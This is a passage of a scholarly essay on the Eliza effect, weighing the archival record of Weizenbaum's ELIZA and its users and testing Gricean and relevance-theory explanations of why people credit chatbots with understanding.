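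He told the story again in his 1976 book, in a passage that Berry and Ciston quote. The events are nearly the same, but the "long period of time" has become "many months", and he now infers that she "surely knew" it was only a program because she had watched him for so long. He also says he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the computer, and by "how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it". He adds that when he suggested recording everyone's conversations to examine them, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts.

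Weizenbaum's conclusion changed most between the two versions. In 1967 he wrote that DOCTOR was "certainly fun" and might be useful for analysing conversations, although he wanted future programs to reveal their misunderstandings instead of hiding them. By 1976 he saw the same kind of behaviour as evidence of "powerful delusional thinking". His articles from the 1960s show some concern but little sign of shock, although IEEE Spectrum describes the discovery as a profound shock that defined his thinking over the next decade. In 1966 he had already pointed out that people were making important decisions in response to computer output, and that ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding. He added that "a certain danger lurks there".

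The secretary's request is credible evidence that she wanted to use ELIZA in private even though she knew what it was. Weizenbaum was there, and he published the story soon afterwards. But he doesn't report what she typed or why she wanted him to leave. If she was given the usual instructions, she was supposed to discuss a personal problem while her employer watched her type. She might have asked him to leave even if she thought the program understood nothing. The people who objected to the recording plan could also have worried about Weizenbaum reading their words, whatever they thought of the program.

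### The edited dialogue and the "young lady"

The conversation that begins "Men are all alike" has probably shaped ideas about ELIZA's users more than any of these reports. Weizenbaum's 1976 book presents it as an exchange between the program and "a young lady". Berry and Ciston found several versions of it and hand-edited records showing that someone tidied the text before publication.

The earliest version quoted is dated 22 March 1965. After the program says it is sorry to hear that the user is depressed, she answers, "He's right. I am unhappy." In the 1966 article, "He's right" has become "It's true". The March version, which never mentions a mother, then has her say that perhaps she could learn to get along with "father". A version from later in 1965 adds a line at this point, in which she says she needs some help and "that much is clear". In 1966 this became "that much seems certain",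 and the person she hopes to get along with is "my mother". Her answer when the program asks if it pleases her to believe it is afraid of her also varies. The text stays the same from 1966 onwards.

Some of these changes are only stylistic, but others could have affected the program's replies. In the published script, the rule that produces "Tell me more about your family" applies only to sentences containing the word "my". The March sentence about getting along with "father" does not contain it, so with that script ELIZA would have responded to "perhaps" instead and said that she didn't seem quite certain. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation.

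The dialogue is good evidence of what ELIZA could print, even though it is poor evidence of what any real person typed. In a message on ELIZAGEN, Shrager's website about ELIZA's history, the Oxford philosopher Peter Millican wrote that he suspected Weizenbaum of cheating to make the dialogue more impressive. The reply to "Bullies" uses the last of the script's four memory templates, and Millican thought the program should have used the first. But the recovered code does not take the templates in order, and it produced the same reply when researchers ran it.

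Nobody has established who the young lady was. A 1965 article called her a "distraught young lady", while Weizenbaum's own 1966 and 1967 articles mention only a "user". Berry and Ciston consider whether she was a composite of several people, a fiction or a running joke at MIT. They point out that Weizenbaum enjoyed setting up a trick and then revealing how it worked.

Weizenbaum's book introduces the young lady and the secretary separately and doesn't connect them, though later writers have often assumed they were the same person. The only evidence that they were comes from someone who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s. This colleague told Berry and Ciston that the secretary had demonstrated ELIZA to the colleague during a visit to MIT, and that she was the original young lady. Berry and Ciston could not confirm this from the archives. In August 2024 they added that they were almost certain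 of the secretary's name and were discussing how to acknowledge her. Knowing her name would not show that she wrote any of the dialogue.

Treating the two women as one person makes the secretary's story more dramatic, because readers can then imagine that she sent Weizenbaum away to tell the program about her boyfriend and her father. Pruijt (2006), in *Social Interaction with Computers*, writes that Weizenbaum witnessed his secretary "confiding sensitive personal problems to the program". Neither of Weizenbaum's versions includes this detail.

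### The experiments at Massachusetts General Hospital

While developing ELIZA, Weizenbaum met Gardner Quarton, a professor of psychiatry at Harvard Medical School who worked at Massachusetts General Hospital. In a 1972 interview quoted by Berry and Ciston, Weizenbaum recalled that many psychiatrists in the area were "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for psychiatric use. Quarton's group was more cautious and helped him resist the others. The enthusiasts presumably knew ELIZA was a program, so if they overestimated anything, it was how much it could do for patients.

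Quarton and his colleagues Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch wanted to use ELIZA to study conversation itself. They published two papers in the *Journal of Psychiatric Research* in 1967. The first, *Man-machine natural language exchanges based on selected features of unrestricted input*, is about developing the computer as a tool for studying communication between two parties, and the second is about using it. When two people talk, each constantly adjusts to the other, so it is hard to tell whose behaviour caused a change in the conversation. Shrager reports in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that the researchers valued ELIZA because it "allows the stabilization of one party". With one side of the conversation fixed, they could systematically test hypotheses about the other.

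Their subjects used Weizenbaum's own version of ELIZA with a script called YapYap, which differed slightly from DOCTOR. Berry and Ciston reproduce a short extract from the second paper. The subject reports having been very depressed, and the program responds with a request to hear more about these feelings. The subject explains that they usually start "whenever I go to work". After a second request, for a little more detail, the subject begins another explanation, which breaks off mid-sentence. Both requests would fit almost any complaint, and the subject treats each as reasonable.

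The experimenters were not mainly interested in what subjects believed about their partner. But in a passage that Shrager quotes, they complain that the program's plausible conversation "often leads to dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer". They thought such disputes could distract people from what the program might teach them about communication. The complaint shows that people who saw plausible conversations with ELIZA in the 1960s disagreed about whether the computer was intelligent, so not everyone fell for the program.

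More of the conversations came to light in 2024 in the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had worked with the hospital group for a time. The papers included printouts of sessions with the group's subjects, which *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* describes as the only known examples of real people conversing with the original program. Researchers also found the YapYap script in the archive. When they ran it, it reproduced the program's replies exactly, which is strong evidence that the printouts are accurate.

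These printouts are better evidence of how people conversed with ELIZA than Weizenbaum's polished dialogue. They can show whether subjects answered the program's questions, changed the subject or complained about its replies, but not, on their own, whether subjects thought the program understood. The person who explained that the depression started at work could have typed the same words while believing that a doctor was reading them, that a clever machine was analysing them, or that an experimenter would look at them later. To tell which, researchers have to know what the subjects heard beforehand and ask them afterwards what they thought.

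### Whether Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study interpretation

Shrager argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a computer prints, not as a chatbot. In his account, DOCTOR was only a demonstration of what the platform could do, and its fame hid ELIZA's original purpose.

Shrager's argument begins with "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", an article Weizenbaum published in 1962, before he came to MIT. In it, Weizenbaum described a simple strategy for the board game gomoku and wrote that a program using it created "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". He also sarcastically suggested measuring an AI programmer's success as the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on. Shrager concludes that Weizenbaum was already more interested in the observers than in the program. He finds the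 same interest in the full title of the 1966 article, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines.

Further support comes from a signed outline that researchers found among Weizenbaum's papers in 2024. He seems to have planned it as a companion to the ELIZA article but never finished it. He begins by observing that people in a conversation can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said. He then proposes experiments on such misunderstandings and how people correct them. ELIZAGEN reports that the outline ends with the instruction to "build a mathematical model".

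The outline is good evidence that Weizenbaum wanted researchers to use ELIZA in this way, but weaker evidence of why he started writing it, since he could have thought of the experiments after seeing how people reacted. The historian Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him, says instead that he became interested in language and wondered whether simple rules could produce seemingly complex responses. Hay studied an early printout of the program and script and got the impression that Weizenbaum had worked without an overall plan, making a series of small changes that each helped to hide how little the program understood. These changes are compatible with Shrager's account, since anyone studying an illusion needs a program that can produce it, but they fit at least as well with Weizenbaum experimenting to see what worked.

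Weizenbaum did not carry out the experiments, whatever he intended. His colleagues at MIT mainly explored the program's uses in teaching, while the hospital group used it for psychological research.

Shrager's other claim, which matters more for explaining the Eliza effect, is that ELIZA's users were giving meaning to their experiences, as people do all the time, and that this ordinary process sometimes goes wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that the illusion depends on some abnormal error. His view is hard to reconcile with Weizenbaum's talk of delusion in 1976, but it agrees with Weizenbaum's earlier articles, where he wrote that people make generous assumptions about human partners too. The historical documents show that Weizenbaum was thinking along these lines in the 1960s, but they can't show that the explanation is correct.

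*Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026), a book by Shrager and seven co-authors, adds to the case that ELIZA was more than a simulated therapist. In a summary of the book, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) identify at least five major versions of the program, from 1965 to 1968 or later. The archives also contain evidence of several other scripts, including one that taught mathematics, one that responded to poems about the Belsen concentration camp, and one that parodied Richard Nixon. Later versions could run several scripts at once and pass information between them, and teachers used the program at MIT and Harvard. The source code for these later versions is still missing.

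Weizenbaum's reports of users' emotional involvement with ELIZA concern one script, DOCTOR, which he had designed to keep the conversation going even if that meant hiding the program's misunderstandings. Another script, which he described in 1967, showed users exactly what information the program lacked. When a user asked for the area of a ball, the program asked whether it should assume that the ball was a circle and, after the user said no, whether it was a sphere. The famous reactions are therefore evidence about only one way of presenting ELIZA, in a role that gave users good reason to expect vague questions.

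### ELIZA in present-day Turing tests

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment close to the rigorous test that Weizenbaum asked for, with ELIZA included as a baseline. Each judge held two typed conversations at the same time for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, then decided which partner was human. Judges chose ELIZA over the real person 23 per cent of the time. They chose GPT-4o, a large language model, 21 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.5, when instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 per cent of the time.

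Judges chose ELIZA as the person 23 per cent of the time, but some of them may have been guessing, so fewer than 23 per cent may have been convinced. A judge who guesses at random will choose the program half the time, so the result would have been the same if 46 per cent of judges had guessed and the rest had recognised ELIZA. Judges still identified the person much more often than chance would predict, so ELIZA clearly failed the test.

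In an earlier paper, *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen discussed why anyone still took ELIZA for a human. Its replies reveal little and lack the helpful, wordy manner that people now associate with chatbots. Some judges thought it was too bad to be a modern AI system and concluded that it was a person being deliberately uncooperative.

Jones and Bergen's test is hard to compare directly with the situation at MIT. Its judges were trying to expose a machine, had a real person to compare it with, and lived at a time when chatbots were common. DOCTOR's users were told to play a patient, and probably few had seen a computer answer in English before. ELIZA's poor performance in the test is compatible with Weizenbaum's report that some subjects in the 1960s were hard to convince that it was not human. It is also weak evidence about people like his secretary, who knew from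 the start that she was using a program.

### Which popular claims the record supports

Writers began to simplify the story early. *ELIZA manual*, which accompanied a 1981 home computer version, states that the program soon became famous for making people think they were talking "not with a computer but with a person". Weizenbaum's sentence from 1966 supports this for some of his subjects, but not the broader claim that ELIZA generally fooled its users. The best-known example of such a mistake, the story of the angry vice-president, exists in several versions and is doubtful. Pruijt finds it hard to believe because it depends on too many coincidences, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also told the story, suggested that it might be a myth.

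The claim that people responded personally to ELIZA while knowing it was a program has better support. It rests on Weizenbaum's testimony about his secretary and the colleagues who objected to his recording plan. His statement that users were deluded goes beyond this testimony. Pruijt calls the published information about ELIZA's effect on its users anecdotal, which fairly describes Weizenbaum's stories, although Pruijt's article does not cite the hospital experiments.

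In other anecdotes, ELIZA made a quite different impression. Jeff Barnett worked at the System Development Corporation in California, which obtained a copy of the program in the mid-1960s. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* includes his 2014 recollection that, after an article in *Playboy*, so many therapists telephoned to offer their expertise that the company had to prepare a standard reply. He also recalls that two psychology professors from the University of California, Los Angeles, came to see the program, laughed, and kept saying it was perfect. One of them eventually explained that it was perfect for showing students how not to do this kind of therapy. Barnett and his colleagues later used ELIZA to amuse spouses who visited the laboratory at night and got in the way. He was recalling events from nearly fifty years earlier, and his anecdotes are no more systematic than Weizenbaum's,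 but they describe people who enjoyed the program, or wanted to improve it, without any sign that they thought it understood them.

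## The Gricean explanation, premise by premise

The boat-ride example in Weizenbaum's 1966 article already contains most of the Gricean explanation. A patient who hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, and so still feels understood.

Weizenbaum added that speakers defend this impression by crediting their partner with background knowledge, insight and an ability to reason. They then interpret the partner's next remarks in light of these qualities, which they supplied themselves. He noted that the impression can be an illusion even between two people. With ELIZA, nearly all of the apparent understanding comes from the user, who dresses the program's replies in what Weizenbaum called "vestments of plausibility".

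In 1967 Weizenbaum let readers try this on themselves. He reprinted the conversation that begins "Men are all alike" and wrote that anyone who had found it smooth and natural had gone a long way towards confirming his point. Every reply except the one to "Bullies" responds only to the line just before it, so any continuity in the others is an illusion. The demonstration can work on people who know what ELIZA is, but it doesn't isolate what the reader adds, because the user's lines were written or edited by a person. Those lines follow from one another and may make the whole exchange seem continuous.

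### Two recent versions

In *The unspoken rule of conversation*, the linguist Rodriguez Louro (2024) asks why some people are so easily convinced that a chatbot is a kind of person. She starts from research by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, who argue that people mistake fluent language for thought. She thinks this leaves out how conversation affects the people in it. On her reading of Grice, people follow the maxims and assume that others do too, so they try to find relevance "at all costs" when someone makes an irrelevant comment. They learn this way of interacting in childhood and carry the habit over to chatbots.

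Her opening example does not fit this explanation well. A finance worker in Hong Kong paid US$25 million to criminals who had used fake video to pose as his colleagues. He mistook the criminals for people he knew, which is a different error from overestimating what a program can understand. She also describes the cooperative principle as a will to understand one another, and traces the success of chatbots partly to a human need to cooperate. Grice's principle requires no such goodwill, and the explanation needs only that the user expects the partner's remarks to have a point.

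*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes a related argument about text in general, that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". People understand each other partly by working out one another's beliefs and intentions, and they use the same abilities to read something by an absent stranger. The reader builds a partial picture of who the writer is and what they both take for granted. The paper concludes that people bring a "predisposition to interpret communicative acts as conveying coherent meaning and intent" to any text, whatever produced it.

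In one of their cases, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, a translation program turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The police attributed the threat to the man, not the program, but they still took words generated by a program as evidence of what somebody intended.

Bender and colleagues also maintain that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, so any implicit meaning readers find there is an illusion. Other researchers dispute this, but people could be predisposed to read meaning into text whether or not a particular model means anything. How much meaning they add will vary. Readers of ELIZA's dialogue supply nearly all the connections between its replies, but a mathematician following a correct proof by a 2026 model does not supply the logic that links its steps.

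### The argument and the "Bullies" reply

Weizenbaum's observations and these two accounts together suggest the following argument:

1. People in conversation presume that their partner is cooperating.
2. Conversational form sets off this presumption even in people who know that their partner is a program.
3. When a reply seems irrelevant or says very little, they preserve the presumption by supposing that some purpose or knowledge lies behind it.
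4. To suppose this is to attribute intent and understanding to the program.

ELIZA's reply to "Bullies", the question about the boyfriend, shows how the steps fit together. If the user treats the program as Grice's driver treats the passer-by, she can reason like this:

1. It has asked whether the bullies have something to do with my boyfriend making me come here.
2. Nothing suggests that it has stopped trying to be relevant.
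3. The question would be irrelevant unless it thought there was a connection, such as that my boyfriend is a bully too.
4. It knows that I can see this connection, since I told it that he made me come.
5. It has done nothing to stop me from thinking so.
6. So it is suggesting that my boyfriend bullies me.

To suggest this, the program would have to remember a remark from the start of the conversation, understand "made" as a sign of pressure, and know that bullies put pressure on people. The user has inferred all three abilities from one question, because the question would have no point without them. The program had actually just output the oldest remark in its memory queue.

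She could also have taken the question to suggest that she gives in to her boyfriend as her father gives in to everybody, or that she came only because she is used to obeying. She can settle on whichever reading seems most perceptive to her and credit the program with it.

### Whether people presume cooperation

Grice wrote that, other things being equal, we assume speakers will follow his principles "in the absence of indications to the contrary". Someone whose car has broken down expects a good deal from a passer-by who joins in under the bonnet, unless there are signs that he is "merely an incompetent meddler". An assumption so easily overturned is plausible in ordinary talk, but it makes the Eliza effect harder to explain, because knowing that a program wrote the text looks like a strong indication to the contrary.

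The presumption also may not hold in every culture or situation. Rodriguez Louro points out that conversational routines vary across cultures, and presents the maxims as describing conversation in Western cultures "at least". *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) cites several researchers who argue that context affects how far people follow the maxims. A witness under hostile cross-examination, for example, may volunteer as little as possible, and the lawyer expects this.

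Such cases are compatible with the idea that hearers presume cooperation, since a guarded answer may be all that an exchange requires where everyone expects one. But if the Gricean explanation is right, they imply that the strength of the Eliza effect should vary with what people expect from conversation. A person used to short, uninformative replies has no lapse to explain when a program prints "Please go on", and so has less reason to imagine a purpose behind it. Weizenbaum's reports cannot show whether the effect varies in this way, since they all concern people around MIT.

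The argument can hold despite some variation, because it relies much more on relevance than on the other maxims. Kitis (1999), one of the critics cited in *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, treats relevance as a "supermaxim" that governs the rest. If people everywhere expect remarks to be relevant, differences in how much information they expect matter less.

The instructions also told DOCTOR's users to play a patient, which gave them a context from the start. Weizenbaum thought that no understanding was possible without an established context, and that strangers have to find one before their conversation can flow. When users dropped the role, the program did badly, and he compared this with human conversations, which also break down when one person's assumptions about the context stop being valid. The role gave users an accepted purpose that could make almost any question seem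 relevant, so their behaviour is weak evidence that conversational form alone would have had the same effect.

### Whether the presumption extends to a known program

A user who knows how ELIZA works has good reason to reject the second step of Grice's pattern, that nothing suggests the speaker has stopped cooperating. Observing the maxims means trying to be relevant and saying what one believes, and a program that only matches keywords does neither.

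*Conversations with Chatbots* finds a similar tension in large language models. The way developers build these models gives us good reason to think the models lack intentions, beliefs and knowledge, yet theories of conversation use these capacities to explain how conversations succeed. Research on whether models can handle implicature has the same problem because, as *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) notes, it usually assumes that producing and interpreting implicatures depends on the specifically human rationality of people who follow the cooperative principle.

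If users reason as Grice describes, the explanation therefore covers only people who think a human is typing, or who have no idea how the program works. It leaves out the people who make the Eliza effect puzzling, such as Weizenbaum's secretary, if she did think the program understood her.

The usual reply is that the presumption is a habit and doesn't depend on a belief about the partner. Rodriguez Louro takes this view and cites Grice's remark that departing from the habit "would involve a good deal of effort". But Grice was describing a habit of speakers, who learned as children to follow the maxims and who find it much easier, for example, to tell the truth than to invent lies. This habit gives hearers a reason to rely on speakers, but that reason doesn't apply to a program, which did not acquire the habit in childhood.

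The habit version of the argument thus needs a hypothesis that Grice did not put forward, that hearers have a habit of their own. This is quite plausible. An adult has interpreted a great many remarks, almost all of them from people, and could easily interpret the next one the same way before considering where it came from. The predisposition that Bender and colleagues describe would work like this. But they present it as a consequence of how human communication works, and only experiments can show whether readers who know the source of a text still supply intentions. Grice also wanted to show that it is reasonable to expect cooperation, which the habit version does not do. When the partner is ELIZA, the habit explains the user's expectation but does not justify it.

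Another reply is that users reason much as Grice describes, but start from the program's reliability instead of a speaker's cooperation. Suppose a driver who has run out of petrol asks a present-day chatbot for help, and it names a garage round the corner. She may infer that the garage is probably open, because developers train chatbots to give useful answers and a closed garage would be no use to her. Her inference resembles the one Grice's driver makes, but she need not suppose that the chatbot intends anything. If similar answers have usually been right, she is not reading too much into the text. An informed user of ELIZA had no comparable evidence that its questions would be perceptive. This reply therefore explains many sensible inferences that people draw from good chatbots, but not the Eliza effect.

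### Whether users look for a purpose or conclude that the program has failed

A user who gets a strange reply can decide that the program has gone wrong instead of looking for a purpose behind it. Weizenbaum allowed for this when he wrote that users will not defend the illusion "against all odds". He thought that the user's image of a partner stays undamaged as long as the replies are consistent with what the user has assumed. A reply that is hard to interpret may even improve the image, because the user thinks up a reason for it that makes more complicated interpretations of later replies seem sensible. When these rationalisations become too massive or contradict one another, the image may crumble, and the user concludes, "He is not, after all, as smart as I thought he was".

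This description is believable but compatible with almost any result. If an odd reply raises a user's opinion of the program, the explanation is that she rationalised it, and if it lowers her opinion, the explanation is that the rationalisations became too much for her. Weizenbaum gave no way to predict which would happen.

*A blind spot for large language models* (2023) reports a similar course of events with ChatGPT. People attribute good faith to a conversational partner, "Griceanly", and expect to build a shared understanding. The researchers found that conversations were often impressive at the start or in the middle, but that the impression "inevitably falls apart" under further probing. They were describing their own experience, and much stronger systems have since replaced the one they used, so "inevitably" may no longer apply. It is still a clear example of users who extended the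 presumption of good faith to a program and then withdrew it.

Invented figures can show what a user ought to conclude if she weighs the evidence. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her partner follows what she says. She expects a partner who follows to make a puzzling remark one time in ten, and a partner who does not to make one half the time. After one puzzling remark, the chance that her partner follows is

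(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18,

or about 44 per cent. Now suppose she believes that her partner is a psychiatrist, and expects even an attentive psychiatrist to say puzzling things four times in ten. The same remark lowers the chance only to 76 per cent. The role protects the illusion because it gives odd remarks an innocent explanation.

It can have very little effect on someone who knows how ELIZA works. If she starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that the program understands her, a puzzling remark should lower that to about 0.8 per cent, even with the generous figures for a psychiatrist. She should treat the remark as a product of the rules. If informed users still look for a purpose behind such remarks, they are not weighing the evidence in this way, and the habit version becomes more plausible.

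Hearers can treat a feature of someone's talk as unintended. In one of Grice's examples, a man asked whether something is true answers that it is certain and lists the evidence at length. If the hearer thinks the length is deliberate, she takes him to mean that the matter is somewhat controversial. If she thinks he is merely talkative, she may doubt that he is as certain as he says, but she does not think he meant to raise that doubt. Similarly, someone who knows that chatbots tend to be wordy can read a long answer without concluding that the subject is in dispute.

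Many replies are also relevant as they stand. When the user complains that the program does not argue with her, it asks why she thinks so, which is a relevant question. Weizenbaum observed that we feel understood when our partner asks what we believe to be relevant questions. A user can therefore credit a program with understanding because its reply fits, without noticing a lapse and explaining it away.

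This matters more for today's chatbots than it did for DOCTOR. Rodriguez Louro considers them generally relevant and clear, if sometimes too wordy, and says their usual failing is to state falsehoods authoritatively. When a falsehood looks true, the user has nothing to explain. She accepts it because she presumes the chatbot is truthful, which is also why lies work. She may well be presuming cooperation, but she isn't searching for a hidden purpose.

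### Circularity, and the step from interpretation to belief

The Gricean explanation may be circular. A cooperative partner shares a purpose and tries to serve it, so a user who presumes that ELIZA is cooperating already treats it as something with purposes. It is then no surprise that she ends up attributing purposes to it. This presumption is part of Grice's definition of implicature, under which a speaker implicates something only if the hearer is to presume that the speaker is cooperating.

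The argument is only partly circular, because the user ends up with more than she started with. She begins with a vague assumption that the program's remarks have some point, and ends by crediting it with a particular opinion about her boyfriend. The argument explains how she gets from one to the other, and why what she attributes to the program fits her own conversation so closely. It doesn't explain why she assumed there was a point in the first place. The habit version can explain that assumption if the habit is triggered by something we can describe without mentioning minds, such as grammatical sentences that alternate with the user's own.

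People can also interpret a remark as if someone meant it without believing that anyone did. A student can work through Grice's petrol example and say what the passer-by implicates, though no passer-by existed. Likewise, ELIZA's user may see that the question implies her boyfriend is a bully, find the implication apt, and know that it arose by chance. She has then carried out every step of the interpretation without overestimating the program.

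The step from there to the Eliza effect requires evidence that the interpretation influences what she believes or does. For example, she might give the hint more weight because it came from "the doctor", or leave out part of her story because she thinks the program has already understood it.

The user could also attribute the purpose to a person. If she knows that somebody wrote DOCTOR's questions, she might suppose that he wanted her to think about the men in her life. Bender (2024), in slides for a conference talk, considers whether a chatbot's text can express its designers' intent. They may intend it to print engaging text that stays on topic, but Bender judges this too far removed from what any particular sentence means. Weizenbaum, for example, intended the template behind the "Bullies" reply to connect an earlier remark with the present one, but he had no opinion about this user's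 boyfriend.

### Relevance theory as a repair

The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber developed relevance theory as an alternative to Grice's maxims. In Cognition and Culture's *Notes on relevance theory*, Sperber recalls that they accepted one of Grice's main insights, that an act of communication raises definite expectations which help the hearer infer what the speaker means. But they doubted that the cooperative principle and its maxims described those expectations correctly. They also wanted to know what mental mechanisms produce interpretations, a goal not everyone in the field shared.

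*Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) begins with the claim that, in thinking generally, something is relevant to a person when it combines with what they already know to yield worthwhile conclusions. Seeing a train arrive is relevant to a passenger who knows the timetable and can conclude that the train is late. Relevance increases with the value of the conclusions and decreases with the effort of reaching them.

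They illustrate both factors with Mary, who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and rings her host to ask what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat", because she can draw more conclusions from it. It is also more relevant than "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46", which leads to the same conclusions but requires her to do a sum first.

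On this theory, human minds have evolved to seek out relevant information automatically, and people who communicate take advantage of this. If a guest leaves an empty glass where the host will see it, the host may conclude that the guest might like a drink. If the guest waves the glass at him, the host can conclude that the guest would like one, because the guest has openly asked for attention and must think the message worth it. Wilson and Sperber call anything designed to attract attention and focus it on what the communicator means an ostensive stimulus. Every ostensive stimulus, including every utterance, carries a presumption with two parts:

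- it is relevant enough to be worth the effort of processing it
- it is the most relevant one that the communicator was able and willing to produce

The hearer therefore considers interpretations in the order they come to mind, and stops when she finds one that is relevant enough or gives up expecting relevance. This does not require the speaker to be cooperative, since even a liar or an incompetent speaker wants the audience to think his words are worth attending to.

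Wilson and Sperber cite evidence from a reasoning puzzle. Participants see four cards, showing 6, 4, E and A, and hear the rule that a card with a 6 on the front has an E on the back. They then choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The correct answer is the 6 and the A, but most people choose the 6 alone or the 6 and the E. In 1995 Sperber and two colleagues put the rule into a story about a machine that had wrongly been printing cards with a 6 on the front and an A on the back. The engineer who had just repaired it stated the rule. The rule now mattered because it implied that no more such cards would appear, and a majority of participants chose correctly. The result supports the idea that people stop at the first interpretation that satisfies them, though the experiment did not test how they treat programs.

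Relevance theory explains the "Bullies" reply more simply than Grice's pattern does. The question puts "boyfriend" and "made you" next to the user's own word, "Bullies". The thought that her boyfriend is a bully comes to mind almost at once and matters to her, so she stops looking for another meaning. She does not have to reason about what the program knows that she knows, or ask whether the question has a less flattering explanation.

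The theory holds up well against the doubts about culture and cooperation. It does not depend on a list of maxims that might hold only in some societies, and its presumption still holds when a partner turns out to be selfish or dishonest. It is less able to explain the response of a user who knows that her partner is a program. An ostensive stimulus is something a communicator produces in order to be understood, and she has good reason to deny that ELIZA produces one.

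Wilson and Sperber's work suggests a possible answer. They suggest that a dedicated mechanism interprets utterances automatically, which they distinguish from the reasoning in Grice's pattern. Young children presumably expect every utterance to be as relevant as the speaker implies. Adults know that speakers can be mistaken or dishonest, but may still expect real relevance by default. If a well-formed sentence on a screen is enough to start this mechanism, even an informed user will interpret it before she considers its source. The hearer's habit could then be described more precisely, as a process with known inputs and a rule for stopping. But Wilson and Sperber write about communication between people, so the claim that a known program's output also starts the process needs separate evidence.

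It remains hard to predict when a user will give up. The theory compares degrees of effort and reward but does not measure them in numbers, so, like Weizenbaum's description, it gives no threshold. It does identify what makes giving up more likely. *Discourse over Discourse* (2023) applies the theory to programs that summarise conversations. Users of these programs expect relevance as they would from a person. The paper argues that text which is hard to read, incomplete or wrong is less relevant to them, and that the extra effort can make a summary useless.

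Difficult wording can also raise expectations. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) discusses a sentence from a policy report that a language model wrote. The sentence goes through six areas, from hiring to educational assessment, before reaching the claim that algorithmic systems raise "profound, multi-dimensional, and deeply interconnected questions about equity". Readers who work through it learn only that such systems raise questions about equity, which they would have accepted already. The paper argues that elaborate phrasing leads readers to expect a reward that matches their effort. A reader who trusts that expectation may assume that the author had something deeper in mind, while another will stop reading. Relevance theory allows for both responses.

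The theory also does not explain how a reader gets from interpretation to belief. Its mechanism produces a hypothesis about what a speaker means, so it still involves intentions. Wilson and Sperber distinguish recognising what someone wants to convey from accepting it, and acceptance depends on trust. They do not discuss what happens to this hypothesis when the reader knows there may be no speaker.

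Their example of the empty glass, however, clarifies what the error would be. The glass can be relevant to the host whether or not the guest meant anything by it. Similarly, a user who regards ELIZA's question as an accident may still notice that her boyfriend behaves like a bully. If she takes the question as a deliberate hint, she also concludes that "the doctor" has noticed it, and only this second conclusion is an instance of the Eliza effect.

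### What the two versions predict

The reasoning and habit versions give the same account of people who think a human is typing, but they differ on people who know their partner is a program.

| Situation | If users reason from what they believe about their partner | If conversational form triggers a habit |
|---|---|---|
| A user learns that the program only matches keywords | She stops attributing intentions to it | She still interprets its replies as intended, though she may correct herself |
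| A user has to respond quickly or is distracted | She attributes no more to the program than before | She attributes more, because correcting herself takes attention |
| The same sentences appear as turns in a conversation or as a printed list | The layout matters only if it changes what she believes about the source | The conversation produces more attributions, even if her beliefs are the same |
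| A program she knows to be simple gives a strange reply | She treats it as a failure straight away | She looks for a purpose first, and gives up if she does not find one |
| She uses the program for several weeks | Her interpretations change as soon as her beliefs do | Her interpretations change slowly, with practice |

An experiment on these differences has to keep the text the same and vary only what readers believe about its source. If informed readers draw implicatures from a good chatbot's answer, they may be relying on its record of useful answers rather than on habit, so a fairer test would use sentences that readers know were not chosen for relevance by a person or a capable program. Researchers would also need to ask separately what a sentence conveys and whether the program understood or intended it, since a reader could find an implied meaning without believing the program did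 either.

Both versions could be partly right. A habit might supply the first interpretation, which the user then accepts, revises or rejects based on what she knows. If so, her quick reactions should fit the habit version, and her considered judgements should fit the reasoning version. This would help explain how someone can respond personally to a program yet describe it accurately when asked.

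Neither version explains why people become attached to a chatbot. The presumption of cooperation concerns what a remark means and why someone made it. People can presume that a tax office's letters are relevant and truthful, and work out what they imply, without growing fond of the sender. A user who misses a chatbot when it is unavailable, or feels comforted by it, may have begun by finding intentions in its replies, but something else must explain the affection. Neither version explains the belief that a program can suffer, either, because a user can think a chatbot has a purpose in asking a question and have no opinion about whether it feels anything.

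## Whether text has meaning when no one intends it

ELIZA's user had to take the marks on the paper as an English question about her boyfriend before she could look for a purpose behind it. If a program's text has its ordinary sentence meaning, she was only reading at that point, and the Eliza effect begins with whatever she added to that meaning. If the text has no meaning, she had already read too much into it, as does anyone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain and takes its reply as an answer.

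### The wave poem

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels gave the best-known argument against meaning without intention in their 1982 essay "Against Theory". As *Against Theory, now with bots!* retells it, someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. While she is reading, a wave leaves the second stanza. Knapp and Michaels thought she could explain this in only two ways. Either an agent capable of intentions, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, wrote the poem, or the marks are an accident of erosion and percolation. If they are an accident, they "merely seem to resemble words" and mean nothing.

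Knapp and Michaels concluded that "the meaning of a text is simply identical to the author's intended meaning" (quoted in Katz 2023, *Presence in Language Learning Models*). They thought language required intentions, so the only real issue was whether computers could have them, which they regarded as an empirical question. According to Katz, their position in 2023 implied that texts by ChatGPT are not really texts. Michaels has defended the claim about intention ever since the original essay, and *What if?* notes that he has often returned to the poem on the beach.

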